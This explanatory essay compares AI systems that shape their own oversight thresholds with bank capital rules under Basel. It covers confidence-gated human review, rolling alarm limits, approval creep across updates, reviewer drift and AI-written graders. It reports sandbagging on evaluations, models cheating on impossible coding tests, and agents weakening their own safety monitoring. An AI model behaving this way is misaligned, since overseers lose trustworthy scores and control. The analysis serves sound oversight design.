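# When AI systems can move the thresholds they are judged by, and what bank capital rules teach about it

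## What it means to influence the threshold you are judged by

A threshold is a limit that makes an overseer act when something crosses it. A speed camera photographs cars above a certain speed, and a reactor shuts down above a certain temperature. Nothing the car or the reactor does changes the limit. An influenceable threshold, by contrast, depends partly on what the overseen system does or reports. An AI system faces one when the program that monitors it takes some of its settings from the system's past behaviour. Banks have faced one since the 1990s, when regulators began to let them use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need. The rules and disputes that followed are the closest large precedent for AI systems.

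### The parts of a check

In a check, an overseer measures something about a system, compares the result with a threshold, and acts if the result has crossed it. The action can be anything from writing a note in a log to shutting the system down.

Suppose an inspector tests the river below a factory. The limit for a certain pollutant is three times its natural background level, and the inspector takes the background figure from the factory's own survey. The survey gives 5 units, so the limit is 15. This month the reading is 18, and the inspector halts production. By next month the factory can get back under the limit in several ways:

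| What the factory does | Pollutant in the river | Reading | Limit | Result on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases less | 12 | 12 | 15 | 80% of limit, pass |
| Dilutes the sample | 18 | 12 | 15 | 80% of limit, pass |
| Reports a background of 7.5 | 18 | 18 | 22.5 | 80% of limit, pass |

So a system can pass because it behaves better, because it distorts the measurement, or because it shifts the threshold. An inspector who keeps only the last column cannot tell which happened. Separate records of readings and limits would show that the new survey had moved the limit, and somebody could then ask why. They would not expose the diluted sample, so the inspector would have to take another one. A higher limit does not prove bad faith, because the first survey may have been wrong. The inspector lacks a fixed reference that the factory's later conduct cannot change, such as a background level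 that someone else measured before the factory opened.

### What bank capital is, and why there is a minimum

A bank funds its loans mostly with money that it borrows from depositors and other lenders and must repay in full. The rest is capital, which OSFI, the Canadian bank regulator, defines in *Capital (General)* as what the owners have invested plus the profits the bank has kept.

Capital is a way of funding a bank's assets, as Farag, Harland and Nixon explain in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer. They warn that it is misleading to think of capital as cash locked away for a rainy day, as people often do. Even the Bank's own *What is capital?* uses the words "set aside". A bank might make £100 of loans with £92 of deposits and £8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay £5, the loans are worth £95, the bank still owes £92, and the owners have £3 left. If borrowers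 fail to repay £10, the bank is insolvent because it owes £92 and its loans are worth only £90.

Banks need capital to absorb losses beyond those they expect. Farag and colleagues describe a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. It can cover that expected loss by charging a little over 5% interest. Nobody can observe in advance how large the additional losses will be, so any capital requirement that follows risk rests on somebody's estimate.

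Regulators don't leave the amount of capital to the bank, because capital is an expensive way to fund a loan and other people bear much of the cost when a large bank fails. Capital is expensive because shareholders generally expect a higher return than lenders do. Governments insure deposits and rescue banks, so depositors and investors who expect a rescue have less reason to watch what the bank is doing. Farag and colleagues explain that the bank then takes on more risk with less capital than it otherwise would. In the 2008 crisis, the British government had to bail out several banks. The country then went through what the Bank of England calls its deepest recession for 80 years, and the number of people without jobs rose by a million.

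The amount of capital a bank must hold depends on how risky its assets are. Regulators give each kind of asset a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts towards the requirement. A bank's risk-weighted assets, or RWA, are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by its weight. The first international rules set the minimum capital at 8% of RWA. A £100 home mortgage had a weight of 50%, so it counted as £50 and the bank needed £4 of capital for it. A £100 loan to a company counted in full, so the bank needed £8.

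There are two ways to write this check down, and they make the threshold look quite different:

- capital ÷ RWA must be at least 8%
- capital must be at least 8% × RWA

The two lines are arithmetically identical, but the threshold on the first is 8%, a number that has stayed in the international rules since 1988. On the second it is a sum of money, which falls whenever RWA fall. If the bank's own estimates feed into RWA, the bank can lower the amount of capital it needs while the published limit stays at 8%. A low risk estimate therefore looks like a distorted measurement on the first line and a shifted threshold on the second. From here on, "threshold" means the requirement in money, because that is the amount the bank must have.

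A bank that wants a better capital ratio can raise more capital, lend less, or move into safer loans, all of which make it more resilient. It can also keep the same loans and capital but lower its estimate of the loans' risk. McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick (2014), in *Basel III C*, a Yale teaching case on banks' risk models, report growing concern that some reductions in capital requirements came from manipulated models rather than a real fall in risk. How far the evidence supports that concern is contested.

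### How the minimum came to depend on the bank's own estimates

The Basel Committee writes the international rules as minimum standards, which its members agree to apply at home. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the committee at the end of 1974, after serious disturbances in currency and banking markets.

The Basel Committee's first accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), set five fixed risk weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. In 1996 the Committee allowed banks to use their own models for market risk, the risk of loss when prices move, which arises mainly in trading. Its *Basel II* (2004) let banks use their own estimates for credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. In 2017 further reforms limited the models, partly through an output floor, which stops a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling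 below 72.5% of the figure under the regulators' own method (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*).

The regulators had reasons for giving up some control. Fixed weights were crude, and the Committee had admitted in 1988 that they involved "broad-brush judgements". A careful lender's mortgages, for example, got the same 50% weight as a careless lender's. Another concern was that a bank that met the official requirement might conclude that it had dealt with its risks and stop developing better ways to measure them. Banks also wanted the change. According to the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), the main feature of the proposal was a response to the industry's request to use in-house models instead of a standard method that the Committee had put forward in 1993. The final US rule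 in the Federal Register (1996) went further, requiring any bank with significant market risk to measure it with its own model and hold capital to match.

For credit risk, the change was limited. Basel II lets a bank estimate certain inputs, above all the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a year. A formula in the rules, rather than the bank's own full model of its loan book, then turns those inputs into a capital requirement. The bank also needs its supervisor's explicit approval. The alternative is the standardised approach, in which the bank's models play no part in setting the risk weights. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018) estimates that only about 100 banks in the world, the largest ones, go to the expense of building their own risk models.

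Basel II deliberately rewarded banks for adopting the more advanced methods, while aiming to keep the overall level of capital roughly where it was. McNamara and colleagues note that internal models typically produced lower capital charges than the standardised approach. A bank with a good model could thus gain both a better understanding of its risks and a smaller capital requirement. A supervisor who sees the requirement fall has trouble telling how much of the fall reflects better understanding.

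### Banks and AI systems

In the parallel with AI, the bank corresponds to the AI system, the capital requirement to the threshold, and the supervisor to the overseer, which may be a person, a team or another program. The bank's internal model corresponds to any parameter that the AI system supplies to its own check, either by reporting a number or through behavior that the overseer uses to calculate one.

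The comparison between banks and AI systems is imperfect. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its capital, and auditors can test whether they do. Mehta (2026), who proposes applying several Basel mechanisms to AI in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that there is no such accounting identity for an AI system's capabilities. An overseer who doubts a number from an AI system therefore has fewer other numbers to check it against.

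Mehta also compares the bank to the company that develops the AI. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, so they write the thresholds for the products they sell. Mehta expects developers to try to improve their numbers under any official scheme without reducing the underlying risk, much as banks did by choosing favourable assumptions for their models.

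A developer's influence over its own safety framework is a different problem from an AI system's influence over the checks on itself, and the two need different remedies. When an AI agent's alarm limit moves with the agent's own behaviour, the developer is usually the overseer and can fix the limit, retrain the agent or switch it off. None of these steps removes the developer's own commercial interest in a lenient safety framework, so someone outside the company has to counter that interest. But an outside regulator may read every published framework carefully and still not know that an alarm inside the company has automatically recalibrated overnight.

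A problem at one level can affect the other. Mehta cites research in which advanced models deliberately underperformed on tests they recognised as evaluations, a behaviour known as sandbagging. If a developer's framework calls for extra safeguards above a certain test score and the model sandbags, the developer sees a low score and leaves the safeguards off in good faith. The developer has not changed its threshold, but the model has distorted the score used to check whether it has been crossed.

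The banking evidence applies most directly to developers because they, like banks, are companies with shareholders and stand to gain from a lighter requirement. For AI systems, only the structure of the check carries over: the overseen party supplies a number that is used to set its own limit. Mehta's paper is a policy proposal without experiments, so it does not show whether AI systems will exploit that structure as banks are said to have done.

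### Influence without intent

A threshold can move without anyone wanting it to, so it would be a mistake to wait for signs of scheming. In 1996 the Basel Committee identified one way this can happen. Banks were to estimate their trading risk from past price movements, and a model that looked back over only a short, calm period could produce a very low measure of risk. The bank's capital requirement would then fall without any trader touching the model. The Committee insisted on at least a year of data, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it, because markets can stay calm for longer than that.

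Selection can also loosen a threshold without anyone intending it. Risk is hard to model, so Money and Banking would expect banks to disagree about the same loans even if none of them gamed the rules, though it suspects that some do. Suppose a bank's analysts build five defensible models of a group of borrowers whose true probability of default is 2%, and the models give 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4%, which average to the true figure. If management adopts the lowest, as it may for reasons that sound sensible each time, the capital requirement will be too small even though every analyst was honest. Training can act on an AI system in the same way. If it rewards the system for passing checks, it strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass, including behaviour that happened to loosen a limit. This can happen even if the system has no plan to loosen the limit and no representation of it.

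Drift is slower and harder to spot. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that firms have relied for two decades on rules that restrict which orders an automated trading system may place, but that these rules do not show whether the policy behind the orders has drifted from the one the firm validated. A system can change while obeying every rule, and if the overseer also resets the limits from recent behaviour, the limits drift with it.

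The scale can also move. One of Mehta's proposed risk measures multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, and it scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system observed so far. If a competitor releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the previous leader's autonomy score drops from 1 to 0.5. If its compute and reach scores stay the same, its measured risk halves even though the system has not changed. Mehta considers this re-anchoring appropriate for a measure that tracks the whole sector. However, an overseer cannot tell from the new score whether a particular system has become safer without also knowing the old scale.

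## How AI systems come to influence their own thresholds

An AI system usually gains influence over its threshold as a by-product of a reasonable decision. A company has too few people to check everything an agent does, so it asks the agent to flag work it is unsure about. An engineer wants alarm limits that suit each customer, so a program calculates them from past activity. A safety team has no time to test every update from scratch, so it only checks that each update is about as good as the previous version. A system can also influence its threshold through the people who judge its work, or through AI systems that help run the tests.

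| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check only the doubtful work | The system's confidence score | A decision to review or not | The system is wrong and confident |
| The limit follows recent behaviour | The system's own record | Today's alarm limit | Bad behaviour becomes normal |
| Each update competes with the last | The last approved version | Approval or refusal | Small losses add up |
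| People judge by eye | The outputs they happen to see | Their sense of what is acceptable | The standard moves with the outputs |
| AI systems help to run the tests | Questions, grades or test code | A test result | The test shares the system's errors, or the system changes the test |

### A confidence score decides whether anyone looks

Suppose a company uses an agent to repair software. It cannot afford to have an engineer read every repair, so it asks the agent to estimate the probability that each one works. Repairs scored below 75% go to an engineer, and the rest go straight into use. The engineer oversees the agent, but the agent's scores determine which repairs the engineer sees.

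This arrangement is the closest of the five to a bank that reports its own risk. The agent's confidence score corresponds to the bank's estimate of the probability of default, but a rule converts it into an amount of scrutiny instead of a capital requirement. In both cases, a lower estimate of risk leads to a lighter requirement.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, consulted in June on twelve practices for financial firms that use AI. Its consultation report describes people stepping in "when the AI's outputs have a low confidence score". Shankar, a governance adviser, objected the following month in *Response to Consultation* that this trigger comes from the system that people are meant to oversee. If the system is wrong but its confidence score is high, the trigger does not bring in a person.

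*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) works out how a biased score affects the threshold. Let p be the true probability that the agent is right.

- Letting the work through costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error, on average.
- Sending it to a person costs one review.

The company should therefore send the work to a person whenever p is below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the best threshold is 75%. Suppose the agent overestimates itself by 20 points. It reports 75% when the true probability is 55%, so work with a true probability between 55% and 75% goes through unchecked. At the bottom of that range, letting the work through costs 1.8 times as much on average as checking it. The bias has lowered the effective threshold by the same 20 points, while the threshold in the company's written policy is still 75%. Similarly,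 a bank's published minimum capital ratio stays at 8% when its risk estimates fall.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 80% of answers scored at 80% should be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of three models on 100 software repairs, which required changes to four files on average. After a model finished a repair, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that it worked. This agent could read the code but not run the tests. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average prediction was 73%, but only 35% of the repairs worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

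Kaddour and colleagues imagined using such scores to accept high-scoring repairs automatically and send low-scoring ones to people. But the agents gave 72% of the failed repairs a score of 70% or more, so a company that accepted every repair in that range would have put most of the failures into use without human review. When the researchers told the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the repair was correct, the share fell to 45%, but each review cost more than twice as much.

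Measurements from later in the year showed smaller gaps in stronger models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had models answer financial questions from a folder where irrelevant documents surrounded the useful ones. The Sánchez figures below cover only the answers that a model scored at 90% or higher, which were most of them.

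| Measured by | Model | When it gave the estimate | Overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | After a software repair | 55 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | After a software repair | 38 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | After a software repair | 34 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B (small) | Before a command-line task | 38–41 |
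| Suvarna and colleagues | Tmax-9B (small) | Before a command-line task | 22–24 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 (large) | Before a command-line task | 13–15 |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6-sol | With its answer | 17 |
| Sánchez | Fable 5 | With its answer | 5 |

The rows do not form a single ranking, because the tasks differ. The last two also rest on only 41 questions, and Sánchez's automatic grader sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its wording, which makes a model look more overconfident than it was. When Sánchez removed the irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of 90% or higher, and the grader marked 21 of them wrong. A rule that sent answers scored below 90% to a person for review would not have sent any of these.

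More favourable evidence comes from short questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a probability with each answer. The researchers scored them by the squared distance between the probability and the outcome. A model that gives 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and gives 25% every time averages about 0.19, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, almost the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident, so overconfidence isn't a fixed property of language models.

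Long tasks seem harder to judge than short questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for a new estimate after every step of a software task. They had expected the estimates to improve as the model learned more about the task, but every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests one explanation, which is that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. More reasoning may not help much. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the amount of reasoning had virtually no effect on how far agents overestimated their results, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one.

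An overseer can correct a biased score by comparing past scores with outcomes. If work that the agent rates at 80% succeeds 45% of the time, the overseer treats a rating of 80% as 45%. When Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction of this kind to GPT-5.2-Codex, the average gap between predicted and actual success fell from 42 points to 1.

The correction has two weaknesses. The first is that it cannot add information missing from the original score. Given one repair that worked and one that failed, the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer rated the working one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Once the overseer corrects a score this weak, nearly every repair comes out close to the average success rate of 35%. With a threshold of 75%, all of these go to an engineer, so the company saves nothing. Scores in other studies carried more information. Barkan and colleagues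 found that most models predicted their own success on tasks somewhat better than chance, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* recommends using the scores to rank cases, but not as probabilities.

The other weakness is that the bias changes from task to task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how readily they passed decisions to a human. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. If an overseer had fitted a correction to one of these tasks, it would have increased the error on the other.

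Training can teach a model to apply the rule, but the number that goes into the rule needs to come from an outside source. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to read an accuracy figure from an outside source, calculate the expected costs and decide accordingly. It then made the right decision almost every time, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. Without the outside figure, the model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84%. Barkan and colleagues found the same pattern when they offered models a series of coding jobs in which they earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. The models chose sensibly given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

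Some products drop the score and let the agent decide when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents make that decision, using 300 programming and database tasks with three to five essential facts removed or muddled in each. An agent could recover the facts only by asking a simulated colleague the right question. The models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but 4–24% when they had to notice the gaps and ask. The GPT models rarely asked. Training a model with a reward for well-aimed questions improved both its questions and its results. Without that training, users would not have been told about most of the gaps, and they would have had no score to question.

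### The limit follows the system's own record

If a score can only rank cases, it makes sense to review the most doubtful share of them instead of setting a level. *LEASH* (2026) does this for computer-operating agents that can hand a task to a stronger agent. It fixes the fraction of tasks to hand over, then sets limits on the uncertainty scores to produce that fraction. If the target is 28% of all tasks, with 10% handed over at the start, the limit that applies during the work must catch 20% of the remaining 90%, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28. LEASH targets a handover rate rather than a probability of failure because it uses only the order of the scores.

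An AI system can influence its own limit when a program keeps recalculating that limit from the latest activity. A limit that someone calculates once, from a fixed set of tasks, does not change.

A hypothetical monitor scores 100,000 actions a day by how suspicious they look and sends the top 1% to human reviewers. Its ranking is perfect, so every bad action ranks above every harmless one. On an ordinary day, 0.5% of the actions are bad. Then the bad share rises to 3%, perhaps because of a new version of the agent.

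| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 500 | 3,000 |
| Actions sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad actions caught | 500 | 1,000 |
| Bad actions missed | 0 | 2,000 |
| Share of bad actions caught | 100% | 33% |
| Share of reviewed actions that are bad | 50% | 100% |

The agent has become six times worse, but the number of alerts has not changed, so a manager who watches the alert count sees nothing unusual. Although the monitor works as well as before, an action now needs a higher score to reach a reviewer because the agent's own bad actions fill the top of the list.

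Two other clues point to the change. Reviewers who used to find that half their cases were harmless now find that none are, and the lowest score among the reviewed actions has gone up. Both clues would be less clear in practice than in the example, because a real monitor makes mistakes. A small random sample is more dependable, because the ranking doesn't affect which actions are in it. If reviewers also check 500 randomly chosen actions a day, they should find two or three bad ones before the change and about 15 after it.

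A moving average has the same weakness. Suppose an alarm goes off when an agent deletes more than one and a half times as many files as its daily average over the past 30 days. A 60% jump overnight sets it off, but growth of 1% a day does not, because each day's figure is only about 1.16 times the average of the previous 30 days. At that rate, deletions double in 70 days and reach nearly 38 times their original level within a year. The Basel Committee had a similar concern in 1996 about banks that measured risk over a short, calm period, because recent experience would determine what counted as risky.

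There are still good reasons to let limits move. The agent in this example may delete more files because the company has ten times as many customers, and the old limit would then set off an alarm every morning until somebody switched it off. Flagging a fixed share of actions also keeps the workload steady for a team that can only review 1,000 a day. But a rule that flags the top 1% treats the number of actions the team can review as the number that deserve review. The company would at least know how much it was leaving unreviewed if it kept a second limit at the old score and counted the actions that exceeded it. In the example, that count would rise from 1,000 to about 3,500, because all 3,000 bad actions and nearly 500 harmless ones would exceed the old score.

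### Each version is compared with the last approved one

Testing each new version against the previous one takes little effort and is often sensible, but it can let small losses add up. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad actions, and the rule allows any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the version it replaces. If the first update catches 89%, the second 88%, and so on, the tenth catches only 80%, even though every update passed. Comparing each update with the original would have limited the total loss to one point.

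Drug companies sometimes have to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, treatments can get worse step by step even though each trial succeeds. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether it would happen to medical AI. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only software that did not change after approval. That year it proposed letting manufacturers agree a procedure for updates in advance and then release them without seeking approval for each one. Software is much easier to update than a drug, so bio-creep could happen faster.

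Feng and colleagues simulated a diagnostic program judged on sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. They compared several approval rules, running each simulation 50 times.

In one simulation, the manufacturer kept submitting slightly worse programs. Each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated between updates. Each update satisfied the rule, but after two updates the program was 1.25 points worse on both measures. In another, more realistic simulation, the updates improved the program for a while, then alternated between making it worse and making it better. The table gives the final sensitivity under four of the rules. Specificity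 was within half a point of sensitivity in each case.

| Approval rule | Updates that slowly get worse | Updates that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last version led to a loss of about seven points in the first simulation, over an average of roughly nine approved updates. Comparing with the original version worked in that simulation but did badly when the software had improved. Once the software identified 80% of ill patients, the rule would still accept an update that identified 70%, because that was no worse than the original. A fixed reference like this keeps software from falling far below where it started, but on its own it lets the software lose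 all its later gains.

The rule in the last row held up in both simulations. It tests a new version against the approved ones from the oldest to the newest and rejects it at the first failure. Any statistical test sometimes passes a version that should fail, so a manufacturer that submits enough versions will eventually benefit from such an error. To limit this, Feng and colleagues gave the procedure a budget of 0.2 expected bad approvals in any stretch of 15 steps. Each test uses up some of the budget, so frequent submissions face stricter tests. In a variant of the rule, a manufacturer gets budget back when it proves that a version is better than the best one so far. Approvals alone don't restore any budget, because a manufacturer could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that were each acceptable as a replacement for the other.

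The stricter rule slows down good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, the approved program averaged 75% sensitivity over the run, compared with 77% under a rule that compared each proposal with the last version. The procedure also assumes a stable world, which is a more serious limit. When Feng and colleagues made the relative merits of the versions change frequently, the rule ended with a program at 63%, while the unchanged original was at 77%. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier method controls errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. Even in a stable world, the procedure cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. Feng and colleagues therefore suggested that human experts could do a full review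 every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

These results come from simulations, and the first scenario was designed to produce the problem. They show what an approval rule permits, not how often manufacturers would submit worse software. The same structure appears with AI systems wherever a developer excuses a new model from full testing because it resembles an old one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a provision for "similarly safe or safer" models. Such a provision allows creep only if a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next. If every reference model must have gone through the full assessment itself, small declines can't build up from one comparison to the next.

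### People's standards move with what they see

People's standards shift with the cases they see, so putting a person in charge of the judgement does not give the overseer a fixed reference. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots between blue and purple and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous research proposals unethical when unethical ones became rare. The shift occurred even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

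A reviewer who behaved like this would resemble the monitor that always flags the top 1%. If an agent improved and clearly bad actions became rare, the reviewer would start to object to milder ones, and the number of complaints would understate the improvement. The opposite effect is more dangerous for oversight, because an agent that often produces borderline work could make each instance stand out less. It seems reasonable to expect that too, although judging dots in a laboratory is very different from reviewing an agent's work for months.

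Standards also change because reviewers learn. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) describes a tool that helps people write automatic checks for language model outputs. It also reports a problem it calls criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them down beforehand.

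Much of this drift is useful. A team that grades customer-service replies might begin with the rule that a reply must answer the question. After seeing replies that answer the question but also promise a refund the company doesn't offer, it adds a rule against such promises. The same team might read its fiftieth reply with a small invented detail and decide that such details are acceptable. The team records both decisions as revised guidelines, but in the second case it has loosened the standard because the system made the same kind of mistake so often.

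Freezing the guidelines on the first day would prevent both the loosening and the learning. A team could instead keep a set of old replies with their original grades and slip some in among the new ones every few months. If reviewers in June pass replies that they failed in January, the standard has loosened, and the team can look at which grades changed and decide whether it agrees with the new ones.

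### AI systems write, grade or alter the tests

People cannot read everything that AI systems produce, so developers increasingly use AI systems to write the checks and grade the answers. The overseer then inherits the grader's mistakes. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira warn that evaluators built from language models share the problems of the models they evaluate, so people must check them too.

*Blind Spots* shows how much depends on the grader. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 100 command-line tasks 32 times, then asked different models to pick an attempt that had worked. Picking at random would have succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have succeeded 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B managed 54% when judging its own attempts. The larger GLM-5.2 managed 65% on the same attempts, closing less than half the gap between Qwen3.5-9B and a perfect judge. In one task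 from a second set, only one of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts worked, but it rated 31 as successes.

Using a different model as the judge helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues this and measures how closely judges resemble the models they grade, using more than 8,000 exam questions for each pair. If a judge shares a misconception with the system it is grading, it will mark the misconception as correct, so answers that should fail will pass even though nobody has lowered the pass mark.

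Kaddour and colleagues asked agents built on models from three companies to predict, before any work began, whether each repair would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but those shared predictions were right only 13% of the time. Telling the agents to look for problems reduced agreement to 44% of tasks and raised the accuracy of the shared predictions to 38%. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right when the models are all biased towards optimism.

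Sánchez compared the mistakes of models from six companies. If the models had failed independently, the correlation between their results would have been close to zero. It was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 after a provisional correction of the grader's errors. Among missed questions, the share that at least four of the six missed fell from 47% to 14%. The mistakes overlapped somewhat under both gradings, but the amount of overlap depended heavily on the grading.

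Models' preference for their own work only partly explains their overconfidence. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than those of another company's model. But Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2-Codex's repairs 19 points higher than its own, and the judge was overconfident in every pairing of judge and author. Swapping the judge would therefore have changed the scores without making them accurate. The problem would spread if many firms triggered their oversight from the same model's confidence scores because, as Shankar pointed out to the FSB, a fault in that model would weaken supervision at all of them at once.

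An AI system can also work on the test itself. Developers use their models to write and repair software, and safety tests run on software. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, states that Anthropic used the model on the model's own evaluation infrastructure. A model can weaken a test without intending to pass it. If it misunderstands what a broken test was for, its repair may let through what the test was supposed to catch. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, and said that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

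It is hard to measure how often a model will exploit a test, because a pass normally looks the same whether the model earned it or not. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass their tests, which means any pass must come from cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently on these tasks, and the stronger ones generally cheated more. Greater ability therefore seems to have mixed effects, since larger models tended to give more accurate confidence scores. An overseer with an ordinary test, which an honest system can also pass, cannot count cheating this way and would need other evidence, such as a second set of tests that the system has never had access to.

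## How bank capital rules let banks calculate their own requirement

Basel II uses banks' own estimates of credit risk through the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which the Basel Committee proposed in *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001). The bank supplies only the inputs to the regulators' formula, so its influence over its own threshold depends on which inputs it supplies and how strongly the formula responds to each.

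### From a borrower to a requirement

The bank first sorts its borrowers into grades. For each grade, it estimates the average probability of default (PD) under normal business conditions. The loss from a default depends on two more numbers. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount a borrower will owe if it defaults, including credit it has not yet drawn but probably will. Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of that amount the bank will lose after recovering what it can, for instance by selling collateral.

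Basel II offers two versions of the approach. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the PD, and the regulator supplies the rest, including an LGD of 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan to a company. In the advanced version, the bank estimates the LGD and the EAD as well.

The formula then produces K, the capital requirement as a percentage of the exposure. Multiplying K by 12.5 gives the risk weight. Since 12.5 is 1 ÷ 8%, applying the 8% minimum to the risk weight returns K.

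A bank can lower the probability of default it assigns to a loan by lowering its estimate for the whole grade or by moving the borrower into a better grade. The grade often depends on human judgement, and at some banks the managers who deal with the customer assign it. OSFI's *Oversight Expectations for IRB Institutions* (2006) calls for someone who does not directly benefit from the loan to complete or approve the rating.

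### The formula for loans to companies

Capital has to cover losses in a very bad year, but the bank reports a PD for an average one. Most of the formula converts one into the other. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) traces the method to a model that Robert Merton published in 1974, in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than the payment it owes. Oldrich Vasicek later extended the model to whole loan books. A company's fortunes depend partly on the economy and partly on its own luck. In a large and varied loan book the luck averages out, so the state of the economy determines how many borrowers default. The formula sets the economy at a level so bad that a worse year should come only once in a thousand years, and works out the PD for that year:

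- bad-year PD = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]
- K = LGD × (bad-year PD − PD) × maturity adjustment
- RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD

The second line subtracts the ordinary PD because interest and provisions should already cover expected losses. The remaining pieces are:

- R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) ÷ (1 − e^(−50))
- maturity adjustment = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)
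- b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

| Symbol | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Average chance of default within a year | The bank |
| LGD | Share of the exposure lost in a default | The regulator (foundation) or the bank (advanced) |
| EAD | Amount owed at default | The regulator's rules (foundation) or the bank (advanced) |
| M | Maturity of the loan in years | Normally 2.5 (foundation) or the loan's own terms (advanced) |
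| R | How closely companies' fortunes follow the economy | The regulator, by a formula that uses the PD |
| b | How strongly maturity affects the requirement | The regulator, by a formula that uses the PD |
| 0.999 | Confidence level: capital should suffice in 99.9% of years | The regulator |
| N, G | The standard normal distribution function and its inverse | Standard mathematics |

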